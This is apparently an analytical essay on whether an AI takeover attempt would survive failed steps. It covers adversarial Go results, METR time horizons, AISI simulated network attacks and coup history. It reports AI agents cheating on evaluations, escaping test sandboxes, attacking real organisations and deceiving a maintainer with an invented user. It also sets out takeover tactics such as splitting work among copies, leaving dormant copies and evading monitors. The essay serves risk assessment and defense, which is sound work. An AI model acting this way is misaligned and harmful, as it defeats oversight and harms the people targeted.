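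One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Playing without computer help, the researcher beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

A skeptic can take this as evidence that a superhuman AI might fail against people who know its weakness. But the nine-stone game also supports the pessimist. The researcher won from what should have been a hopeless position by knowing exactly how the opponent would go wrong, which is also how Leela beats people. If an AI found a comparable blind spot in human institutions, a large advantage in resources might not save them.

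Repairing the weakness proved difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses, each against newly trained attackers:

- KataGo's developers added examples of the ring trick to its training. The original attacker then won no games, but after further training with a slight variation of the trick it won 92%.
- The researchers trained a defender and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. A new version of the attack still beat the final defender about 90% of the time when the defender searched only a little, and 42% of the time when it searched much further.
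- They built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, in case the original design was at fault. It lost to ring attacks as well.

Most of these variations would make little difference to a human player, who can learn the general idea and apply it to rings of any shape. The programs seem to have learned narrower lessons from each example.

The attackers could play against a copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and it did not learn between games. AI companies can study their own models in a similar way before releasing them, but people fighting an escaped AI might not have an exact copy, and the AI might change during the conflict.

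A program can also have a blind spot and still win most of the time. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a blocked position that a beginner can recognize as a draw but Stockfish rates as a win for one side. Stockfish still beats every human, because such positions are rare and people can seldom force them. Professionals and enthusiasts practiced with KataGo for years without noticing its weakness. People who relied on a similar flaw in an AI would need to find it in time and get the AI into a situation where it mattered.

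### From the board to a takeover

The game results support the pessimist's first reply more strongly than the planning programs could, because the games include an opponent who is trying to win. They show that a much stronger player can often recover from a serious disadvantage when the opponent makes mistakes. But the conditions of these games would be hard to reproduce in a takeover.

Game-playing AIs can practice extensively, and losing a practice game does no harm. Ataraxos completed 163 million games in training. An AI could rehearse parts of a takeover, such as persuading someone in a simulated conversation, but it would have much less evidence about how governments would respond to an attack than Leela has about how humans play chess.

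The rules of a game are also fixed and known. Leela's opponents can't add pieces or agree to ban a type of move that keeps beating them, whereas people facing an AI could change their laws, disconnect networks or bring in allies. But the AI could also do things that nobody had considered, so the lack of fixed rules doesn't clearly favor either side.

The rules of chess let Leela keep playing after it loses a piece, but people who discovered an AI's takeover attempt might shut the AI down before it could recover. If Leela's opponents had a 1% chance of disconnecting it on each move, they would disconnect it in about half of all 70-move games. The Generals.io agent lost only one of 23 games against another program, because its internet connection failed.

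Chess players also know when the game has begun and can count their opponent's pieces. An AI might suffer a setback without anyone realizing it had been attempting anything, and it would then have time to recover, which Leela never has.

Finally, chess handicaps can be measured. After more than a million games, the Leela team can estimate how strong a person has to be to play Leela evenly with an extra knight, rook or queen. No such record exists for conflicts between people and AI, so nobody can tell whether an AI's loss of a data center or a group of human allies would be more like losing a knight or losing nearly every piece.

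## How well do current AI agents handle long tasks and failed steps?

Leela and the other game-playing programs recovered from bad positions in games with fixed rules, after enormous amounts of practice. AI agents, language models that use tools such as a web browser, work in less orderly settings. Researchers have measured how long a task these agents can finish and whether one mistake leads to more. In a test that went wrong, they also saw what an agent did when a person refused to cooperate.

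### The length of task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures agents by their time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled professionals on software tasks, and the agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

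An agent's 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. METR's typical long task resembles repairing a complex program in which each fix reveals another fault. A thousand one-hour math problems wouldn't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4 a time horizon of about 4 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this prediction was much too low.

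Agents are reliable only on tasks much shorter than those they complete half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a May 2026 METR report on the best public models of that February and March. Their 50% horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, was about 12 hours, but their 80% horizon was about an hour and a half. METR judged that the companies' unreleased models probably reached at least 16 hours at 50% and three to four hours at 80%. Even an 80% success rate per step would be too low for a long plan in which every step must succeed. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

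These numbers are rough, and the 12-hour estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 hours to more than 60. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The rate of growth is more certain. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

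Cheating also makes agents' success rates harder to interpret. METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted such runs as successes. In the May report, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. Cheating could be a sign that agents are good at finding another route when the intended one is hard, but these agents did so in test software without active defenses, and METR caught many of them afterwards.

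By May, METR considered any reading above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few long tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's assessment. According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that needed judgment, such as scoring philosophical arguments, where they fell short of people. Within a year, they had improved at designing new AI tests from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

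### The half-life of an agent

A time horizon at 50% doesn't determine how an agent would do on a task ten times as long. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple answer. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Its success rate then falls exponentially, as the number of atoms in a radioactive sample does, and its 50% horizon h is its half-life:

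success rate on a task of length t = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 12-hour half-life would complete a 24-hour task 25% of the time and a 48-hour task 6% of the time. It would be 80% reliable only on tasks under 4 hours, and 99% reliable only on tasks of about 10 minutes or less.

Ord found that this model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, even though that curve has an extra adjustable parameter. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. If so, the skeptic's multiplication would describe real agents quite well.

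Later analysis weakened that conclusion. Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve,

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

where κ (kappa) shows how the failure rate changes. If κ is 1, this is the half-life model. If κ is below 1, the agent becomes less likely to fail in the next minute the further it has come. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model tested, and for people too, and suggested that agents succeed by overcoming problems as they go. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that the constant rate was probably wrong.

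The choice of curve matters a lot on long tasks. The table compares three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The κ of 0.6 is at the low end of Hamilton's range for the best models. The last column uses METR's type of curve, adjusted to give an 80% horizon of an hour and a half.

| Human time for the task | Half-life model | Hamilton's curve, κ = 0.6 | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
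| 1.5 hours | 92% | 82% | 80% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 35% | 39% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 20% | 28% |
| 500 hours | about 1 in 3.5 trillion | 0.15% | 8% |

Five hundred hours is about three months of full-time work, probably much less time than human experts would need for a takeover. The half-life model gives the agent practically no chance of succeeding at a task that long, while METR's type of curve gives it one chance in thirteen. The measured 80% horizon is evidence against the half-life model, but METR's tests in early 2026 included no task longer than 30 hours, so they couldn't show which curve is accurate at 500 hours.

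### Recovery, or just easier tasks?

A falling failure rate would support the pessimist's first reply if it came from agents fixing their mistakes, but it could also appear if agents never fixed any and some tasks were easier than others.

Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour for some agent, and the other half have a half-life of 100 hours. The agent completes 75% of one-hour tasks and 47% of ten-hour tasks, nearly all of the latter being the easier kind. If it had the same constant failure rate on every task and still completed 75% of one-hour tasks, it would complete only 5% of ten-hour tasks. The agent's chance of failure never changes during a task, but the averages alone could make it look as if the agent gets better as it goes along.

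*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no curve of success against task length, however precisely METR measured it, can rule out a failure rate that rises during each task. Hamilton's result is therefore compatible both with agents that recover well and with agents that get steadily worse during a task.

Tasks differ a great deal in how reliably an agent completes them. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third of them and failed in all six on another third. If each run had been a coin flip, all six would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

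This matters for the retry model, in which an AI has the same odds on every try. If an agent fails at a step because the step is beyond it, the sixth attempt will probably fail like the first, and each attempt is another chance to get caught. But an agent that knew which steps it could do reliably might choose a route made up mostly of those, and could then do much better than its average success rate suggests.

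Repeated runs give some information about what happens during a task, because they show how much of the variation comes from the task itself. Zhao cites an anonymous paper that used METR's repeated runs to correct for differences in difficulty. After the correction, the failure rate appeared to rise during a task instead of falling. But the correction relies on the assumption that difficulty doesn't depend on a task's length. Interpreting the result as a change during a task also requires assuming that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao directly tested the second kind of assumption on a task simple enough to check every step.

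### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An AI agent can fail a real task because of a bad plan, missing knowledge or a slip in carrying out the plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested for slips alone. They gave language models the plan and all the facts they needed, and had them look up numbers and keep a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones could do a single step perfectly.

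The models also became less accurate as they went along, partly because the record of previous turns contained their own mistakes. When the researchers inserted errors into that record, the models were more likely to make new ones. Making the models bigger didn't solve this, but models trained to reason before answering were much less affected. For an AI with this problem, setbacks would be more dangerous than the retry model implies, since each failure would lower its odds on the next step.

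Zhao's experiments in November 2026 also examined the effect of task length. A model started with a number, multiplied it by one listed value and added another, then repeated this with the result. Zhao gave 100 such chains to Qwen3-8B, an open model, each in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model got all of those first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

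The first 24 steps were thus harder when they were part of a longer task. Most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions, and asking for more steps added little. Zhao found an even larger drop in a second model, gpt-oss-20b, when comparing 48 steps with 96. Li and colleagues (2026), whom Zhao cites, similarly found that models did unrelated subtasks less accurately when they had to do several together.

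The failure rate also rose as Qwen3-8B worked through the long version. If the rate had been constant, the model's chance of completing all 48 steps would have been the square of its chance of completing the first 24. The actual chance was about 50 percentage points lower than that. A rising failure rate is the opposite of what Hamilton thought METR's data showed, but the comparison is not entirely fair to agents. Zhao counted a run as failed at its first wrong step, so the experiment couldn't detect any ability to recover. Both models are also small compared with the leading ones.

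Given these results, an AI planning a takeover would have reason to divide the work among copies of itself. It could give each copy a short task and only the information it needed. That would avoid the longer instructions, but someone or something would still have to combine the results and notice when one was wrong.

### A million steps without an error

Dividing up a long task can be very effective. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used language models this way to solve the Towers of Hanoi, the ordinary version of the disk puzzle from the planning competition. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move would have spoiled the run. A model that was right on 99.9% of moves would make about a thousand errors on average.

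The researchers gave each move to a fresh copy of the model, which saw the current position and the method for solving the puzzle but not the long history. Several copies answered the same question, and the system made a move only when one answer led by a set number of votes. It also threw out malformed or unusually long answers, which were signs of confusion.

Voting works so well because a small lead is strong evidence when errors are independent. If a copy is right with probability p, and all the wrong copies give the same wrong answer, the right answer is the first to lead by k votes with probability

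p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Suppose p is 0.99. With a lead of one vote, the system makes an error on one move in a hundred. With a lead of four, it makes an error on one move in about 96 million, so it has a 99% chance of completing the whole puzzle. The number of votes needed grows only slowly as the task gets longer.

A skeptic who multiplies the error rates of a single AI can therefore be wrong by many orders of magnitude about what a team of copies would do. The copies make nearly all their mistakes before the team acts, when mistakes do no harm. But the puzzle has known rules and one correct move at every point, and the models didn't have to invent the method. If all the copies share a blind spot, like KataGo's for rings of stones, they will vote for the same mistake. Voting could help an AI check the wording of a message to a possible ally, but it couldn't settle whether the ally would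 report it.

### Work inside the AI companies

The companies' employees give agents tasks that METR's benchmark didn't include. In November 2026, OpenAI published data on how its agents do in practice in *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model.

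A long plan is likely to need both kinds of work. If it required one task of each kind, the agent would complete both about 20% of the time, far below its average on single tasks. This unevenness would hurt a takeover plan unless the AI could avoid the tasks it does badly or get people to do them.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work shows how misleading the benchmarks are. Naam converted a different index of AI ability into METR's units and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model in September. The corresponding figures from inside the companies were about 12 minutes at OpenAI (133 times shorter) and 9 minutes at Google (177 times shorter).

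The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Some of the tasks might also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If a quarter of the tasks at every length were impossible, no agent could be 80% reliable, even on five-minute tasks. Naam's comparison is still a good reason not to assume that an agent with a 12-hour horizon can do any 12-hour job. METR makes the same point about its benchmark, whose tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

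### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether agents can complete a chain of hostile steps. Its researchers build simulated computer networks and give an agent a starting point and a goal. One simulation, The Last Ones, represents a company's network and has 32 steps. Another, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system and has 7. Later steps depend on what the agent gained in earlier ones, so these tests are closer than most benchmarks to a plan built on footholds.

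Progress has been fast. AISI reported in March 2026 that, with the same computing budget, the average number of steps completed on the company network had risen from 1.7 for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Giving models ten times as much computing improved their results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign that the gains were leveling off. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reported that by May, Mythos had completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and had become the first model to complete Cooling Tower.

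With only ten attempts, the true success rate behind 6 successes could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. But a rise from 30% to 60% would require only a small improvement in each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, the agent would need to pass each one 96.3% of the time to finish in 30% of attempts, and 98.4% of the time to finish in 60%. Because the probabilities of passing each step multiply, small gains in reliability can turn a long plan that usually fails into one that usually works.

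These networks had no active defenders, and the agents faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. They could therefore recover from most failures, and more computing let them keep trying. Suppose, in the retry model, that an agent has a 20% chance of passing a step on each try. If it has unlimited tries and can never be caught, it will eventually complete all 32 steps. If each try also carries a 1% chance that a defender will notice and end the attack, its chance of completing them all is only 21%, and extra computing can't raise it. With a 0.1% risk per try, the chance is 85%.

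AISI's results are good evidence that agents can carry out long chains of dependent steps and keep going after failures. They don't measure the chance of getting caught on each try, which the skeptic's argument depends on. An agent trained to avoid detection might set off fewer alarms than these agents did, but it would probably have fewer safe ways to take each step.

### An agent meets a refusal

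An AISI test in July 2026 unintentionally involved real people. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, describes a routine assessment in which agents had internet access and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block misuse. AISI gave seven models the same cybersecurity challenge, in 122 runs total. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* reports that in 10 of those runs an agent went beyond the challenge and acted against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

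Mythos 5, the agent described in the first section, posted malicious code and invented a user to defend it. The maintainer rejected the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive the maintainer, and its deception failed. The episode is therefore evidence that a current agent will persist against a person, but much weaker evidence that persistence works. AISI's count also covers only separate runs of a single challenge, so it can't show whether an agent could keep up such an effort for months while people were looking for it.

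The UK AI Security Institute (2026) replayed the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* to test whether the agent acted as it did because it thought the people were part of the exercise. Mythos 5 didn't attack less often when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic (2026), in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, called the agent's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

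Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved, or they may have held back because they recognized the test. In the second case, similar tests will become less useful for judging how an agent would respond to a refusal outside the laboratory.

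## Does one failed step end a takeover attempt?

The maintainer rejected Claude Mythos 5's malicious code in July 2026, but this had no effect on the AI itself. An AI with a larger plan could have tried another project the next day. In the retry model, each try has a fixed chance of fatal failure, but in practice that chance depends on what people do after a step fails.

### From failure to defeat

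A failed step ends a takeover attempt only if several things happen in turn:

1. Someone notices that something has gone wrong.
2. Investigators recognize it as hostile, not as a software fault or an ordinary crime.
3. They trace it to the AI responsible.
4. Someone with the authority to stop that AI does so in time.
5. The response reaches every copy of the AI, and every other system that has the same aims and could continue the attempt.

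If any link in this chain breaks, the AI has only suffered a setback. The defenders therefore need every link to hold, and the skeptic's point about multiplying probabilities applies to them too. The table assumes that the AI succeeds on half its tries and that all five links are equally likely to hold.

| Chance that each link holds | Chance that a failure is fatal | AI's chance of completing ten steps |
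|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 1% |
| 80% | 33% | 6% |
| 70% | 17% | 21% |
| 50% | 3% | 74% |

An AI that fails half its attempts will fail about ten times while completing ten steps, and it has to survive every failure. If each link in the defenders' response holds 80% of the time, the AI survives two in three failures, so the defenders nearly always win. If each link holds only half the time, the AI survives almost every failure and will probably finish.

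In these figures, each failure is an independent test of the defenders. A lasting gap in their monitoring would improve the AI's odds, as lax defenders did in the retry model. Listing the links can also make the defenders' task look harder than it is, just as listing takeover steps can make the AI's task look harder. A government that suspected an AI system but couldn't tell which one might switch them all off, making the third link unnecessary.

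The second link is difficult because real attacks would be rare and false alarms common. If a monitor flags 90% of hostile runs and 1% of innocent ones, and one run in 10,000 is hostile, a million runs would produce 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Investigators would have to work through more than a hundred false alarms for every real one, and they might overlook an AI whose failure looked like an ordinary bug.

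The fifth link can break even after people have stopped the immediate attack. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, from neutralization, which removes the threat. A hostile AI might leave dormant copies on other machines. If people restored normal service before finding them, they would face the same threat again. The AI could also have help from a system nobody had connected with the failure, such as a later model whose training had given it similar aims.

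### Would a clumsy attack warn everyone?

Skeptics expect an early failed attack to alert people to the danger as well as end one AI's plans. They call such an attack a warning shot. They argue that the first AI to attack would probably have overestimated its chances, like the video-game player in the first section who charged in too soon.

In a simple model, a thousand hostile AIs each need ten years of preparation to have a good chance of winning, but each has to estimate that period for itself. Their estimates average ten years, with a standard deviation of two. The first attack comes from the most overconfident AI, after about three and a half years on average. With ten AIs it comes after about seven years, and with three after a little over eight. Even with three, there is only a one in eight chance that nobody attacks too early.

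The model assumes that the AIs make independent mistakes. A thousand copies of one AI might all make the same estimate, which would amount to a single guess. Rapid progress also weakens the argument, because a later AI that needed only a year to prepare could finish before an earlier one that had mistakenly settled on five years. And an AI that waited until it was almost certain of winning could misjudge its chances somewhat and still win.

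Pessimists add that a serious failed attack requires an unusual AI, one capable enough to get partway to victory but not all the way, and willing to gamble on poor odds. One pessimist put the chance of such an attack at about 5%. Skeptics answer that an AI expecting its developers to replace it might accept very poor odds, since it would otherwise get no chance.

Even an unmistakable attack would help people stop a takeover only if they responded to it. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security worldwide for decades. The Chernobyl accident set back nuclear power for a generation in several countries. Skeptics expect at least as strong a reaction to an AI that deliberately killed people.

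The response to a failed AI attack would depend largely on what kind of threat people took it to be. Governments have avoided nuclear war partly because each fears its own destruction, but they have been slow to limit climate change, where the costs of acting come early and other countries share the benefits. People who expected a stronger attack to follow might see a failed one as a threat like nuclear war. Others might see it as a defect in one company's product, which the company should fix before carrying on. A weak attack could even reassure people, at least until a second or third one came.

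### What people did after the incidents of 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 show how companies and regulators react when AI agents break out of their test environments and attack other organizations, though none of the incidents was a takeover attempt.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, this happened during internal cybersecurity tests with some safeguards turned down. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Anthropic made a similar disclosure about Claude, which reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

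OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company immediately stopped its leading models from doing research work in which they could run code or use tools with possible internet access. OpenAI restored a more restricted way of running code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the remaining work case by case. On August 18 it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

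The Hugging Face break-in was one reason for this pause. OpenAI had also found early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. Astra was on sale less than four weeks after the announcement. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that customers were using it so heavily by September 11 that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Meanwhile, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea at a staff meeting of a joint pause with rival companies.

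OpenAI described six more incidents on September 16 and introduced a new process for reporting such problems internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). Four days later, a research model that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI admitted that its safety argument had assumed the model could not reach the live internet (Prokerala, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). This time OpenAI stopped the training run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

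That pause lasted until October 1. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It also barred internet access during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it described a full safety case, of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use, as a goal.

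### Which links held?

OpenAI's response was weakest at the first link, detection. Before August, its closest monitoring covered the work it considered most dangerous, but not every training run or use of a model with tools. After the Hugging Face incident it began a broad review of its models' activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, BNN Bloomberg reports. Many of these incidents had therefore gone unnoticed, or at least unreported, for some time. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

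Understanding what had happened was probably easier than it would be in a real takeover attempt. The companies knew they were testing their own models and had records of what the models had done. No one has identified a long-term plan that the models had. Some had been given hacking tasks, so hacking was a natural thing to look for. An AI that had prepared for discovery would be more likely to leave evidence suggesting that there had been an accident or that someone else was responsible.

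OpenAI's new rules tie suspicion more closely to action. Its system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An ambiguous failure should therefore lead to a pause, whereas previously the AI might have been allowed to continue. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds that by November a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If the 30-minute targets from August still applied, issuing an alert and deciding whether to pause could take an hour, about a hundred times as long as stopping the AI. An agent that worked several times faster than people could do a lot in that hour.

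OpenAI and Anthropic both kept developing successors to the systems involved. OpenAI released Astra between its two pauses and resumed training its most capable models after the second. Anthropic produced newer Claude models after its July incidents. If a hostile AI's aims had carried over into its successors, stopping the original would only have set those aims back. But new monitoring and stricter isolation could have made the successors' attempt harder, and better training might have removed the aims.

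Governments moved more slowly. In October, the European Commission asked both companies for more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected organizations in the EU. Stanciuc writes that the Commission was preparing formal investigations in early December, citing a Bloomberg report that they could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but the EU's AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents during testing.

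A skeptic can point out that a fairly minor failure led one of the largest AI companies to stop its most valuable work twice in three months. A pessimist can answer that both pauses were short, competitors did not have to join them, and a second escape happened after the first round of new controls. The pessimist has the stronger argument on whether one failed step ends a takeover attempt, because even a determined effort to prevent another escape did not stop the company from developing the same kind of AI. The incidents are much weaker evidence of how people would respond to an attack that killed thousands.

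### Failed coups

Governments have far more experience with human plotters. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010. Almost half, 227, succeeded, meaning that the plotters held power for at least a week.

This count covers only open attempts, not plots that the police broke up in advance or the conspirators abandoned. Patrick McGowan's count for sub-Saharan Africa from 1956 to 2001 lists 80 successful coups, 108 failed attempts and 139 reported plots that never became attempts. The success rate was 43% for open attempts but only 24% if the plots count as failures. The second figure is rough, because rulers may have invented some plots as an excuse to arrest rivals, and other plots never came to light. It still suggests that judging a long plan by the success rate of its last step overestimates its chances.

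Governments commonly imprison, exile or execute failed plotters, and often punish people who had nothing to do with the plot. After the failed coup in Turkey in July 2016, the government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees. But punishing the leader doesn't always stop the followers. Hugo Chávez went to prison for leading a failed coup in Venezuela in February 1992, and sympathetic officers tried again that November. They failed too, but a new president released Chávez in 1994, and voters elected him president in 1998.

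The German officers who plotted against Hitler survived early failures before a later one ended their conspiracy. In March 1943 they smuggled a bomb onto Hitler's plane in a parcel. It didn't go off, and one of them retrieved the parcel the next day before anyone discovered the bomb. Eight days after the first attempt, another conspirator carried explosives to an exhibition that Hitler was visiting, but Hitler left early. Nobody outside the conspiracy discovered either attempt, so the plotters could continue.

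On July 20, 1944, a bomb exploded near Hitler but failed to kill him. The explosion was clearly an attack, and investigators soon identified Claus von Stauffenberg, the officer who had left the bomb. A firing squad shot him that night. The Gestapo arrested thousands of people over the following months, and the military resistance never made another serious attempt. The plot had also failed in 1943, but it survived until the defenders recognized an attack, identified the attacker and broke up the group in 1944.

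Hitler had survived a failed coup of his own. In the Beer Hall Putsch of November 1923, he tried to force the leaders of Bavaria to join a march on Berlin. Police fired on his supporters in Munich, killing more than a dozen, and arrested him two days later. Everyone knew he was responsible, but a sympathetic court gave him a five-year sentence, and he left prison less than nine months after the verdict. The trial had made him known throughout Germany. He rebuilt the banned party, sought power through elections, and became chancellor in 1933.

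The first four links held after the putsch, but the response didn't keep Hitler or his movement out of politics. An AI might similarly survive a failure if its developers thought that it was too useful to give up and that a short suspension or some retraining was enough.

We can't use coups to estimate how often AI takeovers would succeed. Plotters choose when to act and call off many attempts that look hopeless, so a 50% success rate describes only the attempts they thought worth making. An AI would also have to win in every country that could stop it, not just one.

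Failure also has different consequences for an AI than for a human conspirator. An AI company can more or less make exact copies of a captured model and question them thousands of times, which a government can't do with a captured person. The company might learn how the model behaved and find the same weakness in other models. But an AI, unlike Stauffenberg, could be restarted from a backup, and a surviving copy could soon become thousands if it found enough computers to run on.

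### What would make a failure more likely to be fatal?

Better detection would strengthen the first three links. Monitoring is becoming less dependable because newer models can do harder reasoning without writing it down. Records of what an AI has done can partly make up for this if they are outside its control and investigators compare incidents across companies. A strange network connection that might look like a fault at one company would be harder to dismiss if it appeared at five.

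Detection also depends on whether the monitoring systems are trustworthy. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. AI monitors could search far more records than people can. But if a monitor shared the attacker's aims, it might hide the failed step instead of reporting it. Several unrelated monitors would reduce this risk.

An AI is easiest to stop while all its copies run in a few places under one company's control. If it escaped, defenders would have to cut off whatever it depended on. Gruetzemacher argues that an advanced AI would need data centers, networks, electricity, factories and robots to operate worldwide, although a copy might survive in one region with only some of them. Some of this infrastructure would be in other countries, whose governments might disagree about whether the danger was real. Defenders would also have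 to act while the AI still needed systems they controlled.

Switching everything off could cause enormous damage. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends backup supplies of food, medicine and electricity, partly so that officials would be less afraid to order a shutdown. For example, if officials believe an attack would cause $1 trillion of damage and a shutdown would cost $50 billion, a shutdown would look worthwhile only if they thought the chance of an attack was above 5%. If backups cut the cost to $5 billion, that threshold would fall to 0.5%. Officials could then act on a failure that still looked like an accident, instead of waiting for proof of an attack.

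Growing dependence on AI moves that threshold in the other direction. A company that uses AI for its accounts can survive a week without it, but a hospital that has stopped training people to do the work its AI does may not. As AI takes on more jobs, switching off a suspected system becomes more disruptive, even if the system has done nothing to make itself harder to find.

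## Does each gain make the next step easier?

People's growing dependence on an AI is only one change that could make it harder to stop. The retry model left out such changes because it gave every step in a plan the same odds of success. In a real attempt, an AI that gained money and spare copies of itself would be harder to stop but also easier to notice. Whether the later steps of a long plan are more or less likely to succeed than the earlier ones depends on which effect is larger.

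### How footholds could build on one another

An AI that earned money could rent computing power and run more copies of itself. The copies could earn more money and look for access to other computer systems. That access would help hide the operation, because people are less suspicious of activity from a legitimate account than from an unknown one.

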